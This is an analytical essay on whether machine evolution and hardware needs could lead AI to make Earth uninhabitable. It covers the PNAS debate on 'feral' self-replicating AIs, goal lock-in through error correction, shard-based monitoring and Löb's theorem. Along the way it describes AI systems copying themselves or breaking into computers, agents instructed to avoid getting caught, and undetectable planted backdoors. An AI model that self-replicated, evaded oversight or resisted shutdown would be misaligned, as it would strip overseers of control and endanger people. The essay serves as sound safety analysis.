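According to Ellen, these factors compound and shorten the time to "at most hundreds of years". The first three are good reasons to expect machines to evolve faster than living things did. Ellen starts from the 3.4 billion years that life took to produce a species able to wipe itself out. Machine evolution would have to be about seven million times as fast to do the same in 500 years. It might be that fast, but the list doesn't show that it would be. The fourth reason could also lengthen the time as well as shorten it, because a world that is far from ideal for machines leaves them with more to change.

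No one has published a calculation that turns the four factors into a rate. Ellen writes that such calculations are "above my paygrade", and that Sandberg and Landry had planned to work through some of Landry's reasoning at a workshop but got distracted by other discussions. One commenter, also relying on intuition, thought that selection would be so weak, and superintelligent AIs so good at correcting errors, that the effect might not be measurable before the sun died. Without a rate, we cannot tell from the evidence whether the timescale is 500 years or several billion.

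Ellen's one numerical argument is that technology's energy use has grown exponentially for about 1,000 years and that, if this continues, its waste heat will make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years. These two claims are inconsistent. Heating the surface to lead's melting point of 327°C within 400 years would require energy use to grow by about 2.9% a year. If it had already grown at that rate for 1,000 years to reach today's 20 trillion watts or so, the whole world would have started with less than 10 watts, which is not enough to keep one person alive. The trend also covers machines that people run, so it is not evidence about selection inside an AI.

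### Selection among many AIs

Selection among separate AIs is easier to imagine than selection among the parts of one. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition between companies and between armies will make natural selection a powerful force in AI development. He also argues that evolution tends to produce selfishness, so the most influential AIs will have no motivation to cooperate with people.

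Hendrycks gives an example in which some companies tell their AI agents not to break the law, while less careful companies tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. The less restricted agents have more options, so they tend to do better, and other companies copy them. Once AIs develop new AIs, several generations could pass in minutes, and millions or billions in a human lifetime. But a generation that lasts a few minutes is too short to show whether an agent can evade the law for a year, so selection that fast would favour traits that pay off within minutes.

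In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too, and it has often produced meek and obedient animals. They think Hendrycks starts with a definition broad enough to cover deliberate breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection. In their view, the important question is who controls reproduction. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself. People decide which AI systems to develop, release or discard, so today's AIs are domesticated.

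Boudry and Friederich also argue that AI development differs from ordinary biological evolution because designers borrow ideas from many earlier systems and make large, planned changes. This mixes the lines of descent and makes selection much weaker. They do not claim that domestication guarantees safety, since people have bred vicious dogs and an army could breed lethal AIs. They also agree that AIs could become gravely dangerous if they "go feral" by copying themselves without supervision and competing for resources.

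Boudry and Friederich's comparison with dogs does not settle what would happen to a self-sufficient AI, since people would no longer be the breeders. They suggest that the AIs might direct their own evolution, and see no reason why this should be blinder than selection by people. That is a good answer to the claim that machine evolution must be blind. But an AI that chose its own parts and successors would protect people only if that were still one of its goals, and only from dangers it could identify.

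### The exchange in *PNAS*

In April 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published *Evolvable AI*, by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry). They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They think catastrophe is less likely in a breeder scenario, and want people to keep complete control of AI reproduction.

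Their evidence includes decades of experiments with digital organisms. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes Tierra, a digital world that the researcher Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago, in which self-copying programs competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved that relied on their neighbours' code for part of the copying. Their hosts evolved resistance, and other programs then exploited the parasites. Cooperative programs also appeared, followed by cheats. In a later system, Avida, each program had its own protected memory and earned rewards for solving logic problems. When hosts and parasites evolved together there, their conflict repeatedly led to more complex abilities.

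These experiments show that selfish behaviour can evolve in software without anyone designing it. They are weaker evidence that it would evolve inside a well-run AI, because the experimenters built worlds that already met Lewontin's conditions. Ray, for example, wrote programs that copied themselves and designed Tierra to introduce mutations.

Müller and colleagues also doubt that domestication is a reassuring comparison. Farmers can breed cows for more milk without making them harder to control, but developers select AIs for intelligence, which could help them escape control. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. That is a fair counterexample to the idea that greater ability automatically makes a system harder to control, but a chess program can only choose moves on a board.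 An AI that writes software and runs factories has many more ways to affect its own reproduction.

Müller and colleagues disagree with Boudry about how close current research comes to an ecosystem. Müller and colleagues point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that repeatedly rewrites AI agents and keeps promising versions. Boudry replies that human designers chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents reproduce. Müller and colleagues also argue that there is no central breeder, because anyone can copy and modify AI models whose weights are public. Boudry compares this to the thousands of farmers who bred medieval crops without a central plan, and argues that people's varied preferences make it less likely that all AIs will become selfish. I think Boudry is right that this selection isn't blind. But over centuries, whether people can still remove a dangerous trait matters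 more than whether anyone wanted it.

Boudry published a shorter response in PNAS in July 2026. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that even human breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, an AI that fails catastrophically once in a million uses has about a 90% chance of completing 100,000 trials without such a failure. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that dog breeders also judged animals by appearance and behaviour for thousands of years, without understanding genetics. But a breeder who misjudged one dog did not endanger humanity, and could breed from a different one the next year.

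Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but argue that they could allow an ecosystem to begin. The experiments undermine any assumption that AIs will stay domesticated because they cannot reproduce without help. They do not show whether the copies would vary, pass on their differences and compete for many generations. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest assessing whether the whole system around an AI model can evolve, with measurable thresholds for when regulators should step in.

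Boudry agrees that feral AIs would be hard to eradicate and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but doubts that they would end the world. Computer viruses and security software have competed for decades without catastrophe, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But a parasite that kills all its hosts usually dies with them, while a self-sufficient AI could survive without people. Müller and colleagues offer a closer comparison with cyanobacteria, the microbes that first filled the air with oxygen. Oxygen was poisonous to much of the life that existed then, and the cyanobacteria could survive without that life.

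## Whether machines' physical needs conflict with human survival

Selection inside an AI would threaten people only if the effects that help machine parts last or spread also harm people. Landry and Ellen think they do, because hardware and human bodies need different physical conditions. In the last step of the argument for substrate-needs convergence, they reason that parts last longer and multiply faster in surroundings that suit them, so selection favours any effect that makes the surroundings suit them better.

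In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen contrasts this process with instrumental convergence, the more familiar worry that an AI will seek resources to help it reach its goals. For example, an AI might build more computers to simulate the results of its actions more accurately. Better goals would remove that danger, since an AI that cared about people would not take what they need to live. When a commenter wrote that hardware's needs would also give machines a motive to despoil the Earth, Ellen rejected the word "motive", answering that small dinosaurs had no motive for turning the hair-like growths on their front legs into feathers. Even an AI with good goals would have to notice and counteract the process Ellen describes.

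### Needing extremes and tolerating them

Ellen concludes that between the needs of machines and those of living things "there is mostly non-overlap", and gives temperature as the main example. Chipmakers melt silicon at above 1,400°C, which would burn human tissue. Computers run most efficiently in extreme cold, which lowers the electrical resistance of their wiring, but below 0°C ice crystals would destroy human cells. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, more generally, puts the reactions of carbon compounds at roughly −100 to 500°C and those of silica at 500 to 3,000°C. Yen adds that people need oxygen and water, while machines would do better without oxygen, which rusts them. Petillo mentions the deadly chemicals used to make silicon wafers, and considers it uncontroversial that the two kinds of system are incompatible.

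These examples show only that making and running hardware requires extreme conditions in some places. Technicians work beside the furnaces that hold molten silicon. Much of a chip factory is a clean room at about 21°C, and a large factory uses millions of litres of purified water a day. Industry guidelines recommend keeping the air in data centres at 18 to 27°C. Some quantum computers operate within a few hundredths of a degree of absolute zero, inside refrigerators that stand in ordinary rooms. Keeping extreme conditions confined would also benefit the machines, because heating a crucible takes far less energy than heating the land around it.

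Ellen also combines a claim about what hardware can tolerate with one about what it needs, writing that standardised hardware would "be robust over, and need" a wider range of temperatures and pressures than people can handle. A machine that can work anywhere between −40°C and 85°C can also work at 20°C. If, as Ellen says, hardware is easy to standardise because its materials barely react under the conditions on the Earth's surface, then the surface already suits hardware quite well.

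Ellen anticipates part of this objection, calling temperature and pressure misleading examples because an AI could measure and control them. In Ellen's view, the danger would come from innumerable subtler conditions that the AI could not control, but Ellen doesn't identify them, which makes the claim hard to test. One candidate is PFAS, a family of long-lasting fluorine compounds that chipmakers use to pattern and etch circuits. They have spread into rainwater around the world, and some are harmful to people at very low doses. But making and running chips doesn't require PFAS in the groundwater. The compounds get there because containing them costs money, so the conflict is over whether the machines would pay to contain them. Selection could favour leaky factories if the AI failed to measure the leaks, but an AI that found a leak could fix it without giving up anything its hardware needs.

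Oxygen is a better example of a real difference in needs, since people need it and it corrodes machines. But at today's output, the steel industry would take about 1.5 million years to make enough iron to use up the oxygen in the air by rusting. If output grew by 2.3% a year, it would take only about 460 years. Growth on that scale would be dangerous even if machines and people had the same needs.

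### Competition for energy, land and matter

Yen's essay accepts that an AI running on carbon nanotube chips would pose less danger of poisoning, but argues that it would still compete with people for resources, much as people have outcompeted chimpanzees despite being closely related to them. This argument is stronger than the argument that machines need conditions people can't survive in, because it applies to any kind of hardware. The two arguments are also in tension, since machines that thrived only where people could not live would have less reason to want people's land.

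The argument that machines will compete with people for resources requires several things to be true. Machines must keep expanding on Earth until they need what people live on, and must find it worth taking even when there are resources elsewhere. The machine economy must also lack anything that would restrain them, and people must be unable to resist. Human bodies use about 0.8 trillion watts from food, a tiny fraction of the roughly 174,000 trillion watts of sunlight that reach the Earth. Growing that food takes much more energy, because crops capture little of the light that falls on them, and farming occupies about a third of all land. Still, an AI could use most of the planet's energy and leave enough for people.

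*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* considers the objection that machines might stop before consuming the last pockets of life, because each further pocket would be worth less to them. Petillo calls this "grasping at straws", because selection acts on every part of the AI all the time. He asks sceptics to explain why any area would stay off limits. The AI might enforce the limit itself, as governments enforce the boundaries of nature reserves, so Petillo's reply depends on the earlier claim that the AI cannot resist selection.

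Yen argues that a barrier between machines and people would have to be perfect for all time, because machines that got through even one brief gap would multiply and consume everything. The barrier would have to be perfect only if nothing removed the intruders. Rats reached the island of South Georgia on ships and spread for about two centuries, but a conservation project eradicated them in the 2010s. A guardian with far more resources than the intruders could likewise let some through and still protect people, if it found the intruders in time and continued to care about people.

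The time available depends on how fast machines can multiply. *The industrial explosion* suggests that robots might at first specialise in making more robots, because this would be so valuable. It predicts physical limits on how fast anything can be built, but notes that smaller objects are faster to build, just as bacteria replicate faster than larger organisms.

### How growth would heat the Earth

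Ellen's prediction that waste heat will melt lead within 400 years comes from Landry. It relies on the fact that almost all the energy machines use ends up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space.

The Stefan–Boltzmann law makes it possible to check the date. A body radiates power in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so to radiate 16 times as much it must become twice as hot. Averaged over its whole surface, the Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, and its surface temperature is about 288 K (15°C). Suppose that machines add q watts per square metre, and that the greenhouse effect continues to warm the surface in the same proportion. The surface temperature in kelvins is then

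T = 288 × (1 + q/238)^(1/4)

The world now uses about 20 trillion watts of power. Spread over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, that is about 0.04 watts per square metre, which has almost no effect on temperature. If power use grew by 2.3% a year, this figure would increase roughly tenfold every century.

| Years from now | Energy use (trillion watts) | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Average surface temperature |
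|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.04 | 15°C |
| 100 | 190 | 0.4 | 15°C |
| 200 | 1,900 | 4 | 16°C |
| 300 | 18,000 | 36 | 25°C |
| 400 | 180,000 | 350 | 88°C |
| 510 | 2,200,000 | 4,270 | 327°C |

At this rate, the surface would reach lead's melting point after about 510 years. Landry's date requires faster growth, at 2.9% a year. In Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth*, which also assumes tenfold growth every century, the surface reaches water's boiling point after 400 years. The formula gives 409 years, so Landry's date fits boiling water much better than melting lead.

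People would die long before the lead melted, so this mistake does not make the scenario safe for them. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber estimated in 2010 that warming of 11 to 12°C would expose most of the places where people now live to potentially fatal heat stress. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, waste heat would cause that much warming in about 300 years. If self-replicating robots doubled the world's energy use every year, that warming would take about ten years.

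But the calculation assumes that growth continues, and several things could stop it. The formula also treats all the extra energy as new heat, which is right for nuclear power and fossil fuels but not for sunlight that the Earth already absorbs. If machines covered the planet in solar panels and it reflected no light at all, the same formula would give an average temperature of about 42°C. That would still be lethal, but growth in solar power on Earth could not push the temperature any higher.

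Heat would also harm the machines. The solder that attaches most chips to their circuit boards melts at about 220°C or below, and ordinary electronics fail at much lower temperatures. The claim that computers work best in extreme cold is inconsistent with the claim that their needs will lead them to heat the planet until lead melts. An AI acting purely in its own interest would probably stop well before that point. But it might not stop in time to save people, because much of its hardware could work at an average temperature of 60°C.

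Discover Magazine's *How Heat Death Threatens Earth, Even If We Achieve Net Zero* describes two ways for a civilisation to avoid this fate: giving up constant growth in favour of long-term sustainability, or expanding into space. The article expresses doubt that humanity is well suited to the first, but an AI may not share human attitudes to growth.

### Machines in space

A commenter on *The Control Problem* reasonably asked about the rest of the solar system. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so machines that needed more energy would have good reason to leave. A civilisation spread around the Sun would give up almost nothing by sparing the Earth, but it would have to give up much more at the beginning, when all its factories were still on Earth.

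Ellen replied that expecting machines to leave is like expecting an invasive species in Australia to decide to move to another island. Leaving takes resources, so selection would favour the groups of machines that stayed. Ellen also argued that even if most machines left, a few decades of activity by the rest would be enough to end civilisation.

This reply adds the argument that space would be no refuge for people if a growing population of machines remained on Earth. But Ellen also asserts that machines could not coordinate across the whole population, which assumes that control has already failed. A single dominant AI could limit the industry that remained on Earth. A commenter on *The convergent dynamic we missed* similarly proposed that an aligned AI could keep most of its infrastructure on uninhabited planets and prevent anyone on Earth from building a dangerous rival.

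### Symbiosis and restraint

The commenter who asked about the solar system also suggested that people and machines might form a symbiosis, as living things have done before. Mitochondria, for example, which supply energy to human cells, descend from free-living bacteria. Ellen objected that past symbioses joined organic partners, and that a self-sufficient AI would gain nothing from an exchange with people. The second objection is stronger. Yen divides what people could offer into physical labour, intelligence and reproduction, and argues that none would be worth anything to machines that did all three better.

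The history of horses supports the claim that useful partners can become useless. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s but about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and cars replaced them. Horses survived largely because people enjoy keeping them. If people had nothing to trade with an AI, their survival would depend on its goals, but those goals could still include keeping them alive.

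Landry gives a more general reason to expect this. In a comment on Yen's essay, he proposes a "general theory of alignment convergence", which holds that two agents become more or less aligned over time depending on how similar their metabolisms are, meaning how they take in and use energy and matter. Since the metabolisms of machines and people differ down to the molecular level, he expects their alignment to break down. However, similar metabolisms don't ensure alignment, since opposing armies have the same metabolism and tigers metabolise food much as people do. Different metabolisms can even make organisms depend on each other, as when plants take in the carbon dioxide that animals breathe out and release the oxygen that animals need.

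Another suggestion is to merge people with machines, so that there is no clear line between them. Petillo answers that this only moves the conflict inside each individual, and Ellen expects selection to remove the human parts because they would perform worse. Ellen's prediction is reasonable for a competitive market, but less convincing for a society that values the human parts for their own sake and can enforce that preference.

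Societies do sometimes forgo benefits for a long time. The commenter who had suggested symbiosis asked why India still has cows, when its dominant religion could have evolved to allow people to eat them, implying that an intelligent species can refuse for centuries to exploit something within its reach. Ellen replied that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, while human evolution took millions of years, and that cows need almost the same conditions as people and give them milk. She added that some people in India do slaughter cows, whereas restraint among machines would have to be almost universal to prevent extinction.

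The answer about time fails by Landry's own estimate, because 4,000 years is eight times the 500 years in which he expects machines to destroy the ecosystem. The answer about usefulness is better. Another commenter supported it by explaining that a family without enough grazing land can still keep a cow by letting it wander onto other people's land. If the custom is useful in this way, it is weaker evidence that a society can keep up a restraint that brings it no benefit. Ellen is also right that a few unrestrained machines might be enough to kill everyone, but only if the others failed to stop them.

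### Changing the hardware

A commenter on *The convergent dynamic we missed* proposed that if silicon is dangerous to people, an aligned AI could switch to biological computers, nanobots or something stranger as soon as it recognised the danger. Ellen replied that if the new material were organic at every level down to cells and proteins, the result would no longer be artificial and would lack the abilities people expect of general AI. If it still had standardised parts, Ellen argued, substrate-needs convergence would still apply.

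The first half of this dilemma is partly a matter of definition. If organic successors could do the work and leave the planet habitable, nobody would need to call them artificial. Ellen later came close to granting this. When Petillo asked whether the theory would cover creatures bioengineered to do the work of advanced AI, Ellen answered that it would apply "only to a limited extent", or not at all, unless the creatures uploaded their minds to machines. The second half needs an argument that any standardised hardware would be toxic to people. Without one, Ellen has to rely on competition for resources, which would also apply to the bioengineered creatures.

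The commenter suggested that, as a last resort, the AI could upload people to computers before conditions became deadly. Ellen replied that copies made from imperfect brain scans would not be human. Even if the copies were perfect and conscious, the commenter's suggestion would be a poor reply to the claim that biological humans would die out, because it accepts that they would.

### Shutting down in time

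A commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* argued that an aligned AI that cared about people would shut itself down if it discovered that substrate-needs convergence was true. The commenter compared it to a villager who loves his neighbours but is bitten by a werewolf, and learns that at the next full moon he will turn into a monster and kill them all. The villager would kill himself first and, if he were more capable, would also make sure that no werewolf could bite anyone again.

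Landry objected that the story assumes its own conclusion, that the AI is aligned and stays aligned. But the story only needs the AI to start out aligned and stay that way long enough to act. The theory is supposed to apply even to an AI that starts out aligned, so it is fair to ask what such an AI would do if it learned of the danger. Landry also suggested that an AI that found lasting alignment impossible might give up on it and pursue another goal, such as building more capable AIs. But an AI that would let everyone die for the sake of another goal was not aligned in the first place.

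Petillo's answer is more useful because it concerns timing. An AI still in the laboratory might only have to persuade its developers to stop. By the time an AI was running factories around the world, some of its parts might already have become hard to switch off. A shutdown would then first remove the parts that were still easy to switch off, giving the others an immediate advantage. Ellen adds that selection might destroy the AI's ability to shut itself down before the AI discovered the danger.

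An AI could discover the danger earlier, however, because Landry's argument is already on the internet and a new AI could consider it before running any factories. If the argument is right, most human readers wrongly reject it, and the AI might too. An AI that took the danger seriously but expected it to grow slowly could choose to operate for a limited time. The commenter on *The convergent dynamic we missed* suggested that it might spend much less than 500 years improving the world and explaining the dangers of building AI, and then stop. People would then have to take over its work and prevent anyone from building a replacement that would not stop.

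## Whether an AI could keep its goals unchanged

An AI would have to keep certain goals for centuries to contain its factories' fumes, guard people against other machines or shut itself down in time. *AGI and Lock-In* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most developed case that it could. They argue that general AI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals without losing any information, and to build institutions that would pursue those goals for millions and perhaps trillions of years. They define "lock-in" as an event after which some feature of the future, such as the values of everyone in power, is much less uncertain than before.

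Five hundred years is a tiny fraction of a million years, so even a partly successful argument of this kind would count heavily against Landry. But Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such institutions are feasible, not that anyone will build them. They assume that general AI of roughly human ability exists, and suspect that developers could align it with enough time and effort.

### From stored goals to a lasting institution

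The argument has four steps:

1. Store the goals in a mind. Writing preserves too little, since nobody can ask the authors of the Bible about a dilemma that a new technology has created. An institution could instead keep a digital copy of a human brain, or an AI that had spent a long time learning what the founders wanted, and question it about each new case.
2. Correct errors in the record. Digital storage uses discrete symbols, so machines can detect small-scale damage and restore the original.
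3. Spread copies around the world, so that no local accident can destroy them all.
4. Give the institution's essential work to AI systems, which would interpret the goals, carry them out, supervise one another and defend the institution against outsiders.

The simplest form of error correction is a majority vote. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of flipping before the next check, which is far worse than real hardware. With three copies, the majority will be wrong about 0.03% of the time. With five, the error rate falls to about 0.001%, and with 21, to less than once in 10¹⁶ checks. Modern error-correcting codes achieve the same reliability with much less storage. Computers can protect calculations in a similar way, by running each part on several pieces of hardware and passing on the most common result. The number of repetitions they need for each part grows only with the logarithm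 of the calculation's length.

Supervision is harder because an AI has to learn in order to act competently, and what it learns might change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore limit the power of systems that had learned a great deal and give more to those that had changed little. For example, an engineer AI might spend months on a design, but less experienced copies would have to approve each new idea. The institution would often reset its workers to a tested state and test their loyalty in simulated crises. For an important decision, it would start several fresh copies of the original mind, give each the evidence in a different order, and have them compare their conclusions.

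### How long it might last

The three authors consider their case solid on storage and physical protection. They are less sure about alignment and drift, and admit that they "don't have arguments that knowably identify and exclude all possible sources of drift". On balance, they think an institution could probably eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

They are most confident that an institution could last millions of years on Earth, because it could do so even if it stopped all technological and social change. Setting aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They say even a very stable institution could end if it met an alien civilisation of similar or greater power, ran out of usable resources, or faced an unforeseen event on the scale of the universe. None of these is likely within 500 years.

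They worry little about natural disasters. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the existential risk from such disasters is about one in 10,000 this century, and argue that machines would be safer than people. If dust from an asteroid impact blocked the Sun for years, for example, an AI civilisation could run on nuclear power, but people would starve unless the AI also fed them. The argument is about whether an institution and its goals would survive. Human survival follows only if those goals include it and the institution has the means to achieve it.

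### Copies and common causes

Suppose an institution keeps 100 copies of its goals. Each copy has a 1% chance of failing in any year, independently of the others, and the institution replaces failed copies at the end of the year. The chance of losing all 100 in one year is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Over a trillion years, the chance would still be about 10⁻¹⁸⁸.

Now add a common cause, meaning an event that destroys or corrupts every copy at once, and let its yearly probability be c. With n copies, the yearly chance of losing everything is roughly

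0.01ⁿ + c

Extra copies shrink the first term but do not change c. The table gives the chance of losing every copy within 500 years, first with independent failures alone and then with a common cause that occurs on average once in 100,000 years.

| Copies | Independent failures only | With the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 0.05% | 0.55% |
| 5 | 0.000005% | 0.5% |
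| 100 | almost 0 | 0.5% |

With three copies, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the common cause, so the other 97 copies reduce it very little. The institution could reduce the risk further only by making c smaller, for instance by running its copies on several independent designs of hardware and software.

Storing copies far apart can protect them from an earthquake, but not from a flaw they all share. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers across many countries, all of which ran the same security program and accepted updates from the same source. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that error correction assumes errors are independent. Among outside attacks, they are most uncertain about cybersecurity, since a hack might do worldwide damage if power were very centralised.

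The figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰ is therefore almost useless as an estimate of the real risk. Ord's estimate implies that natural disasters add about one in a million per year to c, or 0.05% over 500 years. Bad updates, deliberate attacks and mistakes in a shared design would set the hazard floor for such an institution, and nobody has a comparable figure for them.

### An AI that guards its own goals

In a reply to Ellen, the alignment researcher Tamsin Leake argued that error correction could keep an AI aligned. Leake imagines a first aligned AI that only designs a second one, robust enough to take over the world and keep itself aligned. The second AI would have enough error-correcting code that its copies would suffer practically no corruption before the end of the universe. As the single dominant AI, it could choose the conditions on Earth instead of leaving them to selection.

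Leake states that this requires an AI aligned enough to try its best to prevent disastrous outcomes, even if it had to shut down itself and every other AI, and intelligent enough to succeed. People must also be able to build such an AI before it does large-scale, irreversible damage.

Another reply to Ellen described how a large population of copies could repeatedly check one another's entire software and switch off any copy that had changed. They could use checksums, short numbers calculated from a whole program. With a good 256-bit checksum, a randomly damaged program has only about a 10⁻⁷⁷ chance of giving the right number. For software that should never change, this is about as close to certainty as engineers can get.

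A commenter on *The Control Problem* argued more broadly that people and societies sometimes resist dangerous incentives for generations, and that an AI with superhuman robustness might fail so rarely that nobody would expect a failure even on geological timescales. The commenter also asked why parents can toilet-train an infant if nobody could persuade a machine civilisation to stay off the Earth. Ellen answered that infants depend on adults and have evolved to heed them, while a self-sufficient AI would not depend on people. The commenter replied that alignment research aims to design into AI the tendency to heed others that evolution gave children.

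That is a fair reply, because an AI's designers are free to give it goals that evolution would not. Ellen then restated the problem as whether engineers can build in constraints that will still hold after the machinery has learned new code and produced new hardware. Checksums do not solve this problem, because the software of an AI that learns is supposed to change, and a checksum cannot distinguish a useful change from a harmful one.

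### Errors above the level of bits

Landry and Ellen do not dispute that machines can correct flipped bits. In the discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a defender of their argument grants that backups and redundancy also work well in aircraft, where the software is not constantly changing. Landry and Ellen object that a machine can check a flipped bit against other copies, but may have no reference for a mistaken interpretation, a bad learned skill or a poisonous supply chain, because every bit could be exactly as the program intended. Ellen adds that correcting errors in one layer of a system gives little guidance on how to recognise them in the layer above.

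Another defender gives the example of the Boeing 737 Max that lost a panel covering an unused door in January 2024. Investigators found that the bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing. Error correction in the aircraft's computers could not have replaced them. But Boeing's own design called for the bolts, so somebody could have found the error by comparing the aircraft with the design, and nobody did. The accident is good evidence that organisations forget to check things, but weaker evidence that they have nothing to check against.

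Both sides agree on the central point that error correction, as Finnveden and colleagues write, "does not protect against unpredictable changes that arise from correct processing of data". If an AI kept its goals in a separate file, and learning changed only its knowledge and skills, preserving its goals would mostly mean preserving that file. But a neural network has no such file, because the numbers that developers adjust in training encode its knowledge and motives together. Human values seem to consist of many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and an AI's might too.

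Even storing an AI's goals in a separate file would not entirely protect them from change. A goal such as "protect people" depends on the AI's concept of a person. If that concept changed, the goal's meaning would change too, even if the wording stayed the same.

*AGI and Lock-In* proposes using the original mind's judgement in place of the missing reference. The institution can test for three signs of drift: an experienced AI clearly contradicts the original goals; a less experienced copy, given a faithful summary of the AI's plans, concludes that they break a rule it never wanted broken; or the AI's conclusions depend on the order in which it heard the arguments. If some argument kept leading its systems astray, the institution could refuse to consider that argument again and choose a safe but inferior option.

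Frequent resets would also limit how far an AI could drift. Suppose that each year of learning moves an AI's judgement by one unit in a random direction. After 500 years, it would typically be about 22 units from where it started, the square root of 500. If every move went the same way, it would be 500 units away. An AI that returned to its original state every year would never be more than about one unit away. But it would lose what it had learned each time, and would have to relearn it from records that drifting systems might have written.

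Petillo doubts that an AI can keep learning and stay stable. In the discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, he compares a learning AI to someone who is clever enough to master a new subject but cannot control who they become afterwards. People lack this control partly because they cannot keep a copy of their former self to consult, whereas an AI could.

The copy might not know enough to give a good opinion, though. An AI from 2050 asked to judge a chemical process in 2450 would need four centuries of chemistry explained to it, and the explanation could mislead it or change its values. All the copies would also share the original's mistakes, so their agreement would not be evidence that the original was right.

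Higher-level errors can be checked against references, though these are less reliable than a copy of a bit, so the claim that no reference exists is too strong.

| Error | What an AI could compare it with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped bit in a stored goal | Other copies | A cause that damages every copy |
| Wrong calculation | The same calculation on other hardware | A flaw in a shared design |
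| Bad learned skill | Tests, and copies with different experience | Situations that nobody tested |
| Mistaken interpretation | The judgement of the original mind | Ignorance, or mistakes already present at the start |
| Poisonous supply chain | Measurements of the environment and of people's health | Harm that appears too late |

Some bad behaviour can escape any feasible test. For example, an AI could behave well until it saw the factors of an enormous number that its testers could not factorise. In 2022, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions, someone who trains a network can plant a hidden behaviour that no efficient testing of its outputs will reveal. For some kinds of network, examining the internal numbers does not reveal it either. Their proofs concern behaviour that someone plants deliberately, so they do not show that ordinary learning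 would produce anything so well hidden. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising an AI whenever it meets an input unlike any in its tests, and also inspecting its internal workings.

### A controller that never changes

Another way to keep a reference is to divide the AI in two. A controller that nothing can alter would hold the goals and approve plans, while the tools it directed could learn and change. Any change to the controller would be an error by definition, so checksums could protect it for as long as the hardware lasted.

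Dakara, a commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, proposed an AI made of 100 parts, called shards, that could act only if all of them agreed. When the AI encountered new information, only one shard would learn it and then propose a plan. If the plan was to turn the universe into paperclips, the other 99 would conclude that something had corrupted that shard and replace it.

The 99 shards give more protection the more they differ. If each had an independent 50% chance of detecting a dangerous plan, the chance that all would miss it would be less than one in 10²⁹. If they were identical, that chance would be 50%, because they would either all detect the plan or all miss it. But greater variety also brings more false alarms. If each shard independently blocked 1% of harmless plans, the AI would carry out only 37% of them.

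A more basic weakness is that the 99 shards might know too little to judge a plan. They would recognise an obviously monstrous one, but they might not see the danger in a new industrial process if only the first shard had learned the relevant chemistry. They would have to either learn the chemistry too, and risk drifting, or rely on the first shard's account of it.

An unchanging controller can also go wrong if the information it receives changes. For example, a thermostat might have a permanent setting of 20°C and a replaceable thermometer. If each new thermometer reads 0.1°C higher than the last, then after 50 replacements the thermostat will hold the room at 15°C, even though its setting has not changed and checks on the thermostat itself find no fault. Similarly, a controller with a fixed rule against poisoning people would depend on sensors and models to identify poisons.

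*An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* argues that an ideal reasoner that constantly updates its beliefs by fixed rules does not solve the problem of stability, although it seems very stable. The essay adds that the same issue would arise for an agent with a utility function, a formula that ranks outcomes. In Ellen's perpetual learning machine, too, the code responsible for control might change only rarely, but that would protect people only if the code kept receiving accurate information about them.

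Landry raises a further difficulty, that a more powerful AI needs a more powerful controller. One participant in the discussion put this into a formula:

y = xᵃ − xᵇ

Here x is the AI's capability and y is its effect on the world, where positive is good. The exponent a describes how fast the power to control grows with capability, and b describes how fast the amount that needs controlling grows. If b is greater than a, y is positive only when x is below 1, and the participant thinks such an AI would be too weak to prevent disaster, for instance by stopping others from building a dangerous one.

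The formula illustrates the worry clearly, but its threshold of 1 comes from giving both terms the same weight. If the first term were 100x and the second x¹·⁵, b would still be greater than a, but y would stay positive until x reached 10,000. An AI could do a great deal of good before that point and then stop growing. Designers can also slow the growth in what needs controlling. A thousand parts that can all affect one another form 499,500 pairs. If designers group them into 100 sealed units of ten and let the units interact only as wholes, 9,450 pairs remain. This separation is fairly easy in software. Heat and chemicals cross boundaries more readily, so the method would work less well for factories.

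### Whether an AI can trust its next version

An AI that rewrites its own software must also decide whether the new version will be safe. The strictest standard would be a proof, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this standard hard to meet.

Löb's theorem applies to any formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, that can handle ordinary arithmetic. Such a system can prove "if this system proves the statement, then the statement is true" only for statements that it can prove outright. A system that could prove this for every statement would therefore prove every statement, including false ones.

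To see why, call the system T and the statement P, and suppose that T proves "if T proves P, then P".

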